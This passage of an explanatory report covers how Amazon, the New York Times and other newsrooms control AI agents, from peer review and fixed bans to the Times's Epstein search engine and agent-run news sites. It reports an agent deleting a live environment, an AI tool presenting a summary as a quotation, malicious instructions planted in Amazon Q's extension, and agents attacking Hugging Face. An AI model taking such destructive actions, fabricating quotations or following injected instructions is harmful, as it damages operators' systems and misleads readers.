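Both sides had reasons to tell the story their way. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies and, according to Engadget, had set a goal for 80% of its developers to use the tool weekly. Some employees may have resented that pressure, or Amazon's roughly 30,000 corporate job cuts between October and January.

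### The disputed second incident

The Financial Times also reported a second interruption, this one involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon, so the company was not denying that an incident occurred.

Retellings of the story can blur this distinction. A Reuters summary in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, dates at least two outages at the cloud unit to December, while The Decoder and GeekWire both place them in "recent months". None of these accounts explains what Q did.

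### What peer review covers

After the December interruption, Amazon introduced what it calls "numerous safeguards", including staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

The wording matters because reviewing access is different from reviewing changes. If a colleague only approves the engineer's access to a live system for the afternoon, Kiro could still delete the environment without further review. Requiring approval for each change would mean that a second person sees the deletion before it happens.

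Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, with or without AI. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* also describes an earlier case in which an attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon Q's extension for a popular code editor. AWS blamed an access token with overly broad permissions.

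Peer review also takes people's time, and Quinn argues that the review rule depends on the kind of staff Amazon has been laying off. An unnamed Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were coming to rely on AI so much that they stopped reviewing code altogether. That is one person's impression, but if it is accurate, a review rule does little good.

### The shopping site's outages in March 2026

Three weeks after the Kiro story, Amazon was disputing another Financial Times report, about its shopping site. The site had four serious incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure on March 5 that kept shoppers from checking out, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. An internal document prepared for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference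 before the meeting, but the Financial Times saw both versions.

Amazon responded on March 11 that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. As Amazon describes it, the tool only read and advised, which is level 1. An approval step for the tool would not have helped, because the engineer took the action and believed the advice.

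NDTV relays figures from internal documents obtained by Business Insider. On March 2, wrong delivery times at checkout led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and Q was part of the cause. The March 5 outage led to 6.3 million lost orders, more than 50 times as many. It followed a change to a live system that had skipped Amazon's formal documentation and approval process. If Amazon is right that AI played a part in only one incident, the March 5 outage came from a missing approval, without AI involvement.

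Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 of the systems that matter most to customers. Two people had to review each change, engineers had to document it in an internal tool, and an automated system checked it against Amazon's central reliability rules. Treadwell called this "controlled friction" and described it as temporary. He acknowledged in a note CNBC obtained that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established.

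Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements "for engineers working with AI tools". That is compatible with NDTV's description of the reset as applying to changes in those systems whether or not AI had helped write them. A general rule is also easier to enforce, since a reviewer often can't tell which lines came from a model.

### Separate identities and fixed bans

By June 2026, Amazon was describing a different arrangement from the one the Financial Times had reported. Brandwine said all agents at Amazon have their own identities. The log records that an agent did something "on behalf of Eric", not that Eric did it, and whoever deployed the agent remains responsible. Neither The Next Web nor the French technology site Clubic dates the change, so it may not be a response to Kiro.

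Amazon also limits its agents' permissions in layers. Fixed rules forbid destructive actions, such as deleting whole servers, and each agent has a maximum set of privileges. Within that maximum, Amazon generates a narrower policy for each task. The fixed rules are the layer most relevant to the December interruption, because they would apply even when an engineer's role was too broad. According to Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d'humains pour surveiller certaines IA*, AWS has offered customers a feature called Policy since March. Policy checks an agent's request to use a tool before the tool runs, and its rules sit outside the agent's code, where a security team can audit them.

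Brandwine prefers such rules to repeatedly asking a person for approval, because he thinks people who approve agents' actions all day soon do it badly. The peer review rule is consistent with this view, since reviewing a few changes to live systems each day is much easier than approving several actions a minute.

### Costs, and a check on every action

Other problems in 2026 had more to do with billing and spending than with what agents could delete. In July, Cost Explorer failed again and sent customers estimated bills of up to $2.5 trillion. *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges* (Dina, 2026) attributes the failure to a unit pricing error. In August, *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that a failed internal deployment of Claude for coding tasks had cost Amazon $1.8 million, or about $12,000 a day if spread evenly,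 and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. Some banks limit spending by capping an agent's working time or volume. Such limits would have exposed the problem much sooner.

Amazon has continued to give agents more work. Goldberg (2026), in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator*, says that thousands of autonomous agents wrote every line of a product that imitates AWS on a developer's own computer. Writing a new product is safer than repairing a live service because customers don't yet depend on the new product. Agents could also delete and recreate an environment in the emulator without causing harm.

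On December 1, 2026, at the company's annual conference, AWS chief executive Matt Garman said that nobody would trust an agent with a high-risk task if it had only a 35% chance of doing the right thing. Long tasks can bring the odds nearly that low. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 1,000 steps without an error only about 37% of the time.

AWS announced several products in response, according to TecnoAndroid's *Amazon Web Services, agenti IA affidabili solo nel 35% dei casi*. One gives each agent its own identity. Another, Greenlight, which is in preview, checks every action before it takes effect. A company writes a rule in ordinary language, such as "no bank transfer without approval", and the software translates it into logic and blocks any action that breaks it. The airline Delta is testing Greenlight for rebooking passengers.

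Greenlight can prove that an action obeys the rule as translated, but not that the translation is correct. A rule against deleting live environments would also work only if the environments were labeled correctly. A wrong label would be the same kind of mistake as the engineer's misconfigured role.

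## The New York Times: agents that search but do not write

The New York Times lets AI agents search its archive and large collections of documents, but it does not let them write its articles. Most of the detail comes from its own staff. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches government records about Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who died in prison in 2019 while facing sex-trafficking charges. The Times has since launched a broader tool, News Agent, but has published much less about it.

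### A database of three million pages

On January 30, 2026, the US Department of Justice released about three million pages of documents about Epstein. The Times also counted over a thousand recordings, some 200,000 images and 1.1 million emails in the release. At two minutes a page, 50 people would need a year to read the documents alone.

The department's website has a search function, but editors told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford University, that it was hard to use. Kirsten Danis, the Times's senior investigations editor, compared the files to a "vast dark cave" and said her team had begun with a list of about 30 names and key questions. Keyword search also favors people who already know the story, so it is less useful to a sports reporter who joins the investigation in its second week without such a list.

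The Times built the Epstein Files Engine for reporters who start with little more than a hunch. A language model turns a question in ordinary English into queries in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. It can search three collections:

- **The released files.** These include the January release and earlier disclosures, such as court files. The Times used one AI model to find photographs inside the PDF pages and another to caption them, so a text query can also find a picture.
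- **The Times's archive.** This covers its published articles, including its earlier reporting on Epstein.
- **Other outlets' headlines.** An internal feed collects those that mention Epstein.

The model then puts the results into a report with citations. Many chatbots that answer questions about documents run the same search every time, but the Engine's model writes a new search for each question, so it can combine a name, a date and earlier coverage in ways nobody programmed. But a badly written query can miss pages without producing an error message.

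### One question, three queries

Nguyen and colleagues give an anonymized example in which a reporter asks what the files contain about a certain person and which parts nobody has reported yet. The Engine takes four steps:

1. It searches the released pages for the person's name and a variant of it, leaving out pages that a duplicate filter has flagged.
2. It searches the text of Times articles for the name, newest first.
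3. It searches other outlets' headlines for the name.
4. It combines the results into one report, which cites the documents and covers what journalists have already published.

Suppose the person is a museum director. The first query returns 40 pages, including an email arranging a dinner with Epstein in 2012. The second finds two Times articles about the director, neither of which mentions a dinner, and the third finds no headlines. The report therefore describes the dinner as apparently new and cites the email. The reporter opens the email, checks that it concerns the right person, looks for evidence that the dinner took place and calls the director.

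Each query can fail differently. The third searches only headlines, so if a rival mentioned the dinner deep in an article about someone else, the Engine would still present the dinner as new. The reporter can catch that with a few minutes of searching. If the first query left out a nickname used in the email, the mistake would be much harder to catch, because nothing in the report would show that the email exists.

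### What the Engine can reach

The Engine works at level 1 of the invoice example, and all three published queries only read data. But SQL can also change and delete records, and Nguyen and colleagues do not specify whether the Engine's database login blocks such commands. It probably does, since a read-only login is easy to set up and a search tool needs nothing more.

Reporters reach the Engine through LibreChat, an open-source chat program that can connect to tools through MCP. The Times runs its own copy, so it owns the server that logs reporters' questions. But the documents are stored in BigQuery, Google's cloud data warehouse. Nguyen and colleagues do not name the model that writes the queries. If it runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier receives every question and any text the model reads to answer it.

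That matters little for the files, which the government had already published. The reporters' questions are more sensitive, because the names in them would reveal whom the Times is investigating.

### 4,500 questions and at least 20 stories

The prototype received its first question on February 1, two days after the release. For about a week, the Times's AI team ran questions for reporters and pasted the results into a shared document. Reporters got direct access on February 9. By mid-June, more than 100 journalists had asked 4,500 questions, or about 36 a day.

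Some of this work produced about 60 targeted reports, and at least 20 contributed to published stories. The subjects included Epstein's childhood, his ties to Harvard and the departure of Goldman Sachs's top lawyer. Neither the one-in-three rate nor the ratio of one story for every 225 questions is very informative, because a reporter may ask 50 questions for one article, and "contributed" could mean anything from supplying the idea to confirming a date.

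The AI team also deserves some of the credit. One of the 20 stories, about Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell, ran on February 8, the day before reporters could use the Engine themselves. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run a controlled study of whether the archive and the headline feed helped.

Reporters often asked for profiles of named people. They also asked for unreported financial transactions, timelines of contact between two people and examples of coded language in Epstein's emails. In one case, the Engine searched for the author of an anonymous document by looking for similar writing elsewhere in the files where the author's name was visible. Similar style is weak evidence of authorship, and wrongly naming someone in connection with Epstein could ruin their reputation, so this use needs especially careful checking.

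Most leads failed the reporters' checks, and many of the queries that led to no story concerned living people and unproven allegations. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the Times's verification works, and it is better evidence than BNY has offered about its managers' reviews. But a lead can also fail because it is old news or because nobody will confirm it. The Times has not separated those cases from the Engine's mistakes, so the Engine's error rate is unknown.

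### Three cautions for reporters

The Times gave reporters three cautions along with the Engine:

1. They should not trust its statistical claims.
2. They should treat its reports as fallible.
3. They should verify its findings against the cited documents and always add original reporting.

The first caution matters in this collection because a simple count would show five emails if the government released one email five times. A filter that removes duplicates corrects this but can also remove different emails that look alike, which may make the count too low.

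The third caution, human approval, takes place outside the software. The Engine does not stop a reporter from copying a sentence straight into a draft. Citations make checking much quicker, though, because the reporter can go directly to the right page.

Citations, however, only help a reporter check what the report includes. They could check every one and still not know that the Engine had skipped an important page, so the duplicate filter deserves more attention than an ordinary housekeeping tool.

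### How the duplicate filter works

The release contains many pages more than once, often with a new reference number, a slight tilt or different redactions. Without a filter, an old page could look like a discovery. The Times therefore built a matching tool called Diff, which turns each page into a list of 449 numbers:

- 384 numbers represent the meaning of the text. A language model assigns them so that similar passages get similar numbers.
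- 64 numbers represent the page's appearance. Each is a 1 or a 0 and records whether one spot in a shrunken image of the page is brighter than the spot beside it.
- The last number is always 1, which keeps the calculation from breaking down on blank pages.

Diff gives the text and the image equal weight. For two pages that have both, the score is:

similarity = (text similarity + image similarity + 1) / 3

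Diff flags any pair of pages that scores at least 0.92, where identical pages score 1. Two pages with identical text and an image similarity of 0.76 would just meet that threshold.

Two copies of the same bank form, one filled in for a museum director and the other for a yacht broker, share a layout and most of their words. Their text similarity might be 0.94 and their image similarity 0.90. The score is about 0.95, so Diff flags them as duplicates, even though the only difference between them is the name a reporter would be looking for.

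### 454,000 pages that were not duplicates

After the rush of the investigation, the Times tested Diff on 400 hand-labeled pairs of pages. At the 0.92 threshold, 28% of the pages it flagged were true duplicates (a precision of 0.28), and it caught 86% of the true duplicates (a recall of 0.86).

Diff flagged 630,316 of about 2.7 million pages. At a precision of 0.28, about 176,000 of those were true duplicates and 454,000 were not. The same arithmetic for the other thresholds that Nguyen and colleagues tested gives these estimates:

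| Threshold | Pages flagged | True duplicates | Wrongly flagged | Duplicates missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 82,400 | 52,700 | 29,700 | About 150,000 |
| 0.92 (the Times's choice) | 630,300 | 176,500 | 453,800 | About 29,000 |
| 0.80 | 2,682,400 | 205,000 | 2,477,400 | Almost none |

Lowering the threshold from 0.97 to 0.92 therefore removed about 124,000 more duplicates, along with about 424,000 more pages that were not duplicates.

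These estimates are rough because the sample was small and only one person labeled it. The 95% confidence interval for precision runs from 0.21 to 0.35. The labeler also could not judge about 18% of the pairs, such as those with blank or fully redacted pages. Even if all of those were resolved in Diff's favor, precision would reach 0.43, and most flagged pages would still be mistakes.

In the published example, the Engine's query skips flagged pages. If it skipped all of them, a search would leave out about 18% of the pages that are not duplicates, along with any name that appears only on those pages. The real loss may be smaller, because a comment in the query describes the skipped pages as "re-releases", which suggests that the filter keeps one page from each matched pair. Keeping one page is enough when both are the same, but in the bank form example, the reporter would still miss either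 the director or the broker.

The Times does not count two versions of a page as true duplicates if their redactions differ. Such pairs can be very valuable because one version may show a name that the other hides. If the filter drops the version that shows the name, a search for that name will not find the page.

### The authors' defense of the filter

Nguyen and colleagues argue that no threshold for matching duplicates is both precise and complete. The Times wanted new material to stand out during a breaking story, so it chose to catch most duplicates and accept many false matches. The team adjusted the threshold by hand as reporters commented on the quality of the Engine's answers.

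This is a reasonable choice under deadline pressure, but the reporters' comments were one-sided. Reporters will complain about seeing the same email four times but can't complain about one they never see, so their feedback would have pushed the team toward removing more pages.

Their second argument is that many false matches are useful. Pairs with different redactions can expose hidden names, a form filled in on many dates can help reconstruct a timeline, and groups of similar financial records can lead reporters to parts of the release they would not have known to search. These are good reasons to have a tool that finds similar pages, but much weaker reasons to leave those pages out of a search, because reporters benefit only if the Engine displays them.

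The flagged pages stay in the database, so a reporter who knows about the problem could ask the model to search without the filter. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how often anyone did this or how many useful pages the filter hid. A safer default might be to skip only pairs that score at least 0.97 and list the other matches at the end of the report.

### News Agent

In late July 2026, the Times combined several of its newsroom agents in a single internal tool, News Agent. *New York Times combines newsroom AI agents in News Agent* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarizes reporting by the newsletter News Machines and by Nieman Lab, so many of its details are second-hand. AI drafted the summary and Abu-Fadel edited it. Rubina Madan Fillion, the Times's deputy editorial director of AI initiatives, told News Machines that News Agent was already among the newsroom's most-used AI tools, but the summary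 gives no number of users.

Fillion listed four popular uses:

- searching the Times's 175-year archive
- checking copy against the stylebook
- analyzing large sets of documents
- drafting Freedom of Information Act requests, which ask US government agencies for records

The first three need only read access, and the fourth matches level 2 in the invoice example, as long as a reporter sends the request. A poor draft does little harm, since the reporter can fix it before sending it.

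The Times has also adapted the Engine's approach to other collections, including about 155,000 pages of UFO documents from seven countries and confidential records from Cornell University. Having a model read the Cornell records is much riskier than having one read the Epstein files, which the government has already published. If the model runs on an outside supplier's servers, the supplier would see material that the public cannot. The supplier's contract may forbid it from keeping the text, but outsiders cannot judge this because the Times has not disclosed which models News Agent uses or where they run.

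Journalists must complete training in legal standards before they get access, according to Juliana Castro Varón, the senior design editor for AI initiatives. The training suits a tool that can assemble unproven allegations about a living person in minutes. It affects what reporters do with the results but does not limit what the agent can read.

Reporters can also build their own agents. News Agent can suggest instructions for these agents, and Fillion says journalists make the final decisions about how the agents operate. Abu-Fadel does not report whether anyone reviews the agents before colleagues use them, or whether an agent can search collections that its user is not allowed to see. BNY, by comparison, restricts who may share an employee-built agent and with how many colleagues.

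Limits like these may matter more in a newsroom than in a bank. A source may trust only one reporter at the paper with a set of documents. If a colleague's agent could search them too, the reporter might unknowingly break a promise to the source. The Times may well keep its collections separate, but it has not described how.

The summary also leaves out whose login the agents use and who can shut one down. A kill switch is less urgent for an agent that only reads, because the agent can't make a wrong payment. The switch would still matter if an agent began showing confidential documents to the wrong people.

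### What the Times lets staff do with AI

AI does write some text at the Times, though not articles. Nguyen, who also worked on the Engine, describes Echo, a tool that drafts summaries, search-friendly headlines and social media posts from the Times's own stories, which editors then revise. Nguyen explains in *Inside The New York Times’s A.I. toolkit* that a companion system, Stet, scores AI-generated summaries against a checklist that editors helped write, and shows editors a random sample.

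Cheatsheet, an older investigative tool, has narrower access than the Engine. It looks like a spreadsheet and applies tested steps, such as translating or classifying text, to data that a reporter has uploaded. *The New York Times’s A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*, the Times's own entry for the Online Journalism Awards, describes how reporters used Cheatsheet to score more than six million words of Donald Trump's speeches for themes such as rambling, then reduced the results to a small, checked set of examples. Reporters can choose the model behind Cheatsheet with guidance from the AI team, according to Digiday's *Inside The New York Times’ AI newsroom strategy*.

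The Times's principles for generative AI, which InPublishing reproduces, require any newsroom use to begin with facts that journalists have vetted and end with an editor's review. The Engine begins instead with millions of pages that nobody has vetted, so it fits the principles only if they apply to the article and not to the search that came before it. The Times appears to read them that way, since it tells reporters to treat AI output as leads.

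In February 2025, the Times approved a list of AI products for staff, including Google's NotebookLM and some Amazon tools, according to Semafor's *New York Times goes all-in on internal AI tools*. Staff could use OpenAI's models through the company's business account only with the legal department's approval. The Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023. *The Gray Lady On the Cutting Edge* (Jackson, 2025) reported that staff could use AI for headlines, interview questions and suggested edits, but could not use it to draft or substantially revise an article or give it confidential source material. It is unclear how the ban on confidential material applies to the Cornell records. The ban may cover only outside tools, or the Times may have changed it.

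### A summary printed as a quotation

On April 14, 2026, the Times published an article by its Canada bureau chief that quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as saying something he had not said. An AI tool had summarized his views and presented the summary as a quotation. The passage stayed online for 17 days before the Times replaced it with real quotations, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

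The editors' note, which CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) quotes, blamed the reporter for not checking what the tool had returned. The note did not identify the tool, so the error is not evidence against the Engine. But it does show how the Times's main safeguard can fail, since the false quotation was published even though the rules required the reporter to check and an editor to review the article.

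Software could catch this mistake by searching the cited document for the exact words between the quotation marks and warning the reporter if they are not there. The check would take little effort and would not depend on anyone's attention at the end of a long day. The Times has not described such a check in its accounts of the Engine.

In May, the Times reminded freelancers that they may not submit anything generative AI has produced, modified or enhanced, or any material that someone has put into such a tool. A spokesperson said the message was unrelated to the Poilievre error. The rule is much stricter than the one for staff, which makes some sense because the Times can train its own journalists and log what they do in its tools, but it can't see what a freelancer does at home.

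### AI summaries for readers

The Times has been more willing to let AI write without review in its search feature for readers. In August 2026, it was testing a search page that answers some visitors' queries with AI-generated summaries of its reporting, along with excerpts and links. Tani (2026) reported in *New York Times tests out AI-generated search summaries* that no journalist or editor sees a summary before the reader does.

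Six months earlier, Castro Varón said in La Nación's *La IA es útil para organizar información, pero peligrosa para sintetizar verdades* that the Times was relatively conservative about offering AI to readers because the technology is imprecise and the Times did not want to make them verify its output. The new summaries do leave some of that work to readers, although they draw on edited articles, which are much safer material than raw government files.

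The union that represents Times journalists objects to the test. Jim Luttrell, who chairs its Times unit, called the company's AI policies "meaningless" because management can change or violate them as it likes. The union was negotiating a contract at the time, and its demands included a share of the money from AI licensing deals. Still, Luttrell is right that the Times's limits on AI are mostly its own policies, which it can revise. The union wants the contract to require human oversight of AI. Tani notes that this requirement would make the search tool impractical, since nobody can review a summary written while the reader waits.

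## Other newsrooms: from review of every item to none

The New York Times does not let agents write its articles. Other newsrooms do, and a few let agents publish articles before anyone has read them. For the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics from 13 countries in 2026. Almost all the newsrooms still treated human review as the main safeguard for anything AI generates. That fits the industry's reputation for caution, although people who agree to an interview about governing AI have probably thought about it more than most. The small news sites that entrepreneurs and software developers have built around agents are much less cautious.

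### Three approaches to governance

Some of the newsrooms have no formal policy. Their journalists use tools like ChatGPT without oversight, often because the newsroom lacks the money or time to set it up. If a reporter pastes a confidential document into a personal account, an outside supplier receives it and the newsroom has no log of it. *AI at work* (Gupta, 2026) reports that 56% of journalists in Britain use AI at least weekly, so a newsroom without a policy probably still has journalists who use it.

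Other newsrooms start with written principles, add a committee from several departments and have a person review what AI generates. The Italian daily Domani promises in its *Policy IA* that it will publish nothing AI has processed until the newsroom has checked it. It also forbids sharing confidential documents with unauthorized AI tools. These rules work only if staff follow them. Infobae, a large Spanish-language news publisher, has built the review requirement into its software, according to Opy Morales, its director of AI strategy. Morales told Aspen Digital, which publishes a newsletter on AI and news, that an editor reviews every output and AI never publishes directly. If its AI has no permission to publish, Infobae is at level 2 of the invoice example.

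A few organizations in this group began with their values. In 2019, the Danish publisher JP/Politikens and four universities started developing a "Values Compass", which asks a publisher to define its role in society before it chooses any technology. Factchequeado, a fact-checking group for Spanish speakers in the United States, applied its principles when buying a chatbot for migrants. It chose a supplier in Spain partly because European data protection standards would apply, and negotiated regular automated tests in addition to the checks it runs itself every two weeks. Those tests are better evidence of control than a statement of values because the chatbot can fail them.

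Some larger organizations, including the BBC, the Finnish public broadcaster YLE and Czech Television, have dedicated staff for responsible AI. James Fletcher's team at the BBC covers the whole organization, not just news, and handles governance and risk, principles and policy, and evaluation. Thousands of people at the BBC make their own editorial decisions each day and ask a central team for help when they need it, and Fletcher wants AI decisions to work the same way. His team therefore doesn't check individual stories, much as BNY's boards approve an agent without reviewing its payments. Czech Television appointed its first responsible AI officer, the intellectual property lawyer Veronika Macurova Krizova, in January 2026.

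Sharma's article is mostly about who sets the rules. It does not cover which of these broadcasters' internal systems agents can reach, whether they can change anything there, or whose logins they use. The existence of Fletcher's team doesn't show whether the BBC's permissions are stricter or looser than any bank's.

### What the survey of 448 newsrooms measures

The Reuters Institute also cites a survey by FT Strategies, the Financial Times's consulting arm, and WAN-IFRA, a global association of news publishers. Of the 448 newsrooms that responded, 57% had no "AI representation" in their organizations.

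The Reuters Institute does not define that phrase. It could mean that nobody has formal responsibility for AI like Fletcher's at the BBC, or that no senior manager speaks for AI. Either way, the figure describes management structure. A five-person local paper would have no AI representation even if its editor read every word before publication, while a large publisher could have an AI director and very weak review. The 57% is therefore poor evidence that newsrooms are careless or that they are avoiding AI.

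In the same survey, 64% of the newsrooms still produced news for a single legacy channel, such as print or broadcast, so it is not surprising that many of them had no AI lead. Efficiency was the most common measure of AI's success, with 42% reporting time saved. Measuring only time saved is risky, because a newsroom can save even more time by reviewing less.

### Why review is under strain

Ezra Eeman, who leads WAN-IFRA's work on AI, said in early 2026 that newsrooms had expected AI to take over repetitive tasks. Gupta reports that Eeman found the tools still needed prompting, checking and editing, and often added steps to the work.

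Scroll, an Indian news site, has limited how much AI-assisted work its staff must review. Sannuta Raghu, its head of AI, told the Reuters Institute that editors were going over such text with a "fine-tooth comb", including text they would once have been comfortable publishing, and that this was causing fatigue. The article gives no figure for the limit. As a hypothetical example, an editor who has four hours a day for checking and needs 12 minutes per item can review 20 items. If AI raises the number of drafts to 40, the editor can spend six minutes on each or leave half of them unchecked. A limit of 20 preserves the 12 minutes, but the newsroom has to hold back the other 20 drafts or find another editor. Publishing them unread would spare the editor but expose readers to unchecked text.

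The work also tends to fall to people who are already busy. Annika Ruoranen, who used to lead responsible AI at YLE, said its middle managers were "super packed" with daily work when she had to ask them to take on AI governance too. Reviewers may also trust AI too readily, as the Wharton researchers Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave found in experiments.

Even a careful reviewer can't see some faults in a single story. Fletcher's example is a translation tool that uses male pronouns more often than female ones. One translated article with a "he" in it looks normal, and the pattern shows up only across thousands. Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at JP/Politikens, also wants people to review output in bulk, and expects this to become more necessary as AI does more of the work. Bulk review is useful, but it can't replace reading each item. It would not have kept the false quotation out of the Times, because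 someone had to check that one sentence before publication.

Raghu has developed a way to make that kind of check quicker. Her "News Atom" labels each sentence of a story with its source, attribution and context, so an editor could go straight to the sentences without a source. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, is exploring whether the News Atom could become a shared data standard.

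### Objections from journalists and their unions

By April 2026, unions at the Times, ProPublica and the newspaper group McClatchy had raised formal concerns about AI in the workplace, according to Aspen Digital. Jobs are a large part of the worry. In December 2025, Business Insider began a month-long pilot that published AI-generated stories, including chief executives' obituaries and reports on lottery jackpots, under the byline "Business Insider AI News Desk". Earlier that year it had laid off a fifth of its staff and announced it was going "all-in on AI". TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* quotes an employee at a union rally who said people felt "very threatened" by the rollout. Editors oversee the AI stories, but it is unclear whether they read each one or only run the desk. As at Amazon, layoffs also leave fewer people to review AI's work.

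Other journalists object to handing the writing to AI. The editor of the Cleveland Plain Dealer described an "AI rewrite specialist" who turns reporters' interviews into stories. Many journalists replied that this would make them "mere stenographers", according to the American Press Institute's *We need to learn to talk about AI*. Aimee Rinehart, a senior AI manager at the Associated Press, then told colleagues in an internal chat that resistance was "futile" and that many editors would prefer an AI-written article to a human one. One AP reporter called the dismissal of human writing "insulting and abhorrent", according to Tani's *It's bots vs. reporters at the AP* (2026). The AP said the discussion did not reflect its overall position.

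This also affects accuracy, though managers could dismiss it as professional pride. A reporter who was in the room is the most likely to notice a subtly wrong sentence, and writing the story makes them consider every sentence. If the reporter only files notes, the newsroom has to send them the finished story for the same check.

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required organizations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The rule exempts text that has undergone human review or editorial control, if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. A publisher that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *L'intelligenza artificiale vuole sostituire l'uomo o è l'uomo che vuole farsi sostituire*, a press statement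 that San Marino RTV published.

Article 50 therefore allows a news site to publish AI text that nobody has read, as long as the site discloses that the text is AI-generated. A newsroom can publish AI text without this disclosure if an editor reads each story and takes responsibility for it.

It is much less clear how thorough the review has to be. Macurova Krizova, who took part in the working groups for the EU's code of practice on labeling AI content, doubts that the exemption will work well. "It is very easy not to open the citation snippets," she told the Reuters Institute. An editor who skims an AI draft for 30 seconds and one who opens every source could both claim to have reviewed it and publish it without a label.

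### News sites built around agents

Established publishers are starting to test chains of agents. Mediahuis, a Belgian newspaper group, is trying one for routine news. One agent may scan feeds from parliament, another drafts the story, and others handle fact-checking and legal review. No reporter works on these stories, but a human editor makes the final decision.

Some new sites have gone further and run on agents. Jindex, a database built by the Ukrainian journalist Katya Gorchinskaya, lists about 30 such news operations worldwide. Gretel Kahn covers five of them in the Reuters Institute's *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (2026). Her feature did not audit their accuracy, as Abu-Fadel points out in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (2026), an AI-drafted summary that she edited. Most of what follows is therefore the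 founders' own description.

| Outlet | What agents publish before anyone reads it | What a person checks | Who answers for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuntimeWire (US, technology news) | Stories the system rates as low legal risk | Other stories before publication, low-risk ones afterwards | Ryan Merket, the founder, whose byline is on every story |
| Redazione Zero (Italy) | Everything that passes its AI checks | Complaints and corrections, after publication | Emilio Salmeri, the publisher |
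| Moj Kraj (Croatia, local news) | Drafts that score high enough | Abu-Fadel mentions no human check | Abu-Fadel names nobody |
| Tucson Daily Brief (US, local news) | Routine summaries of news feeds | Higher-stakes stories | Abu-Fadel describes no procedure |
| Journal Métro (Montreal) | Nothing | Every draft | Olivier Robichaud, the editor-in-chief, who verifies each one |

The agents at the first four sites can publish at least some stories without a person's approval, which corresponds to level 4. They mostly read public material, so they pose less risk to confidential records than a bank's agents do. But outsiders write that material and could include a prompt injection, and the result might go straight to readers.

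#### RuntimeWire: the founder reads most stories

Merket, an entrepreneur in Austin, launched RuntimeWire in May 2026. He explained that month in *How I Built RuntimeWire* (2026) that a program checks every 30 seconds which feeds, web pages and social media lists are due for a visit. One agent acts as assignment editor, considering up to 25 candidate stories at a time and dropping anything older than about 48 hours. Other agents write and copy-edit the stories, which go live immediately or wait in a queue.

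In August, RuntimeWire broke the news that OpenAI's agents had used a message board to discuss their attack on Hugging Face. Merket had spotted a post about a talk at the Black Hat security conference and fed the transcript to his agents while the talk was still under way. The system compared the speakers' identities with official documents and records of earlier incidents, according to Arab 48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل غرف التحرير* (2026). Merket decided to publish, and the story appeared about six minutes after he sent the transcript. WIRED, which had reporters in the room, took more than three hours longer. WIRED later noted that RuntimeWire's version had a typo in the subhead and a strange focus.

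WIRED reports that Merket usually reads stories before publication, but if the agents judge that a story poses few legal risks, the AI editor publishes it and he reads it afterwards. Salkever's *what if agentic ai is better at the news than humans* cites RuntimeWire's own estimate that Merket made the final decision on about six in ten stories over a recent month. If that month was typical, agents made the final decision on roughly 800 of the nearly 2,000 stories published by August.

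Legal risk is an odd test for whether to skip review, because it protects the publisher better than the reader. A story that gives the wrong amount for a startup's funding round misinforms readers but is unlikely to get anyone sued. Merket also told an interviewer, in La Nación's *Ryan Merket*, that human judgment is indispensable in deciding whether a story is ready to publish. For low-risk stories, he used that judgment to write the rule, and software applies it.

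Merket told La Nación that he, not the models, is responsible for the stories, and that a byline is a statement of responsibility, not a claim to have written every word by hand. RuntimeWire had issued three corrections by August, or about one for every 650 stories. This very low rate may understate the number of errors, because someone has to notice a mistake before it can be corrected, and Merket has no staff to look for them. He also told WIRED that he had withdrawn some accurate stories because the companies involved asked him to, as a favor from one founder to another. A larger newsroom would probably have had an editor who objected. Having one person in charge of corrections makes it clear who is responsible, but leaves nobody to overrule that person.

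#### Redazione Zero: banned subjects and a complaints route

No person reads Redazione Zero's stories before they appear. Each morning, two agents, one using an Anthropic model and the other an OpenAI model, gather news independently. The system chooses the stories and writes them under a public charter. Separate AI verifiers can block a story, and an automated editor then writes an editorial explaining the day's choices.

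Salmeri, a software developer, limits the harm the agents can do by restricting what they may cover. The charter rules out crime and court reporting, where a mistake could falsely accuse someone, and the site may not give medical advice. These bans resemble Amazon's fixed rules against destructive actions, since both block high-risk actions without relying on a reviewer. But a political story can damage someone's reputation as badly as a court report. Each story also normally needs two independent sources, though two websites that copied the same press release may look independent.

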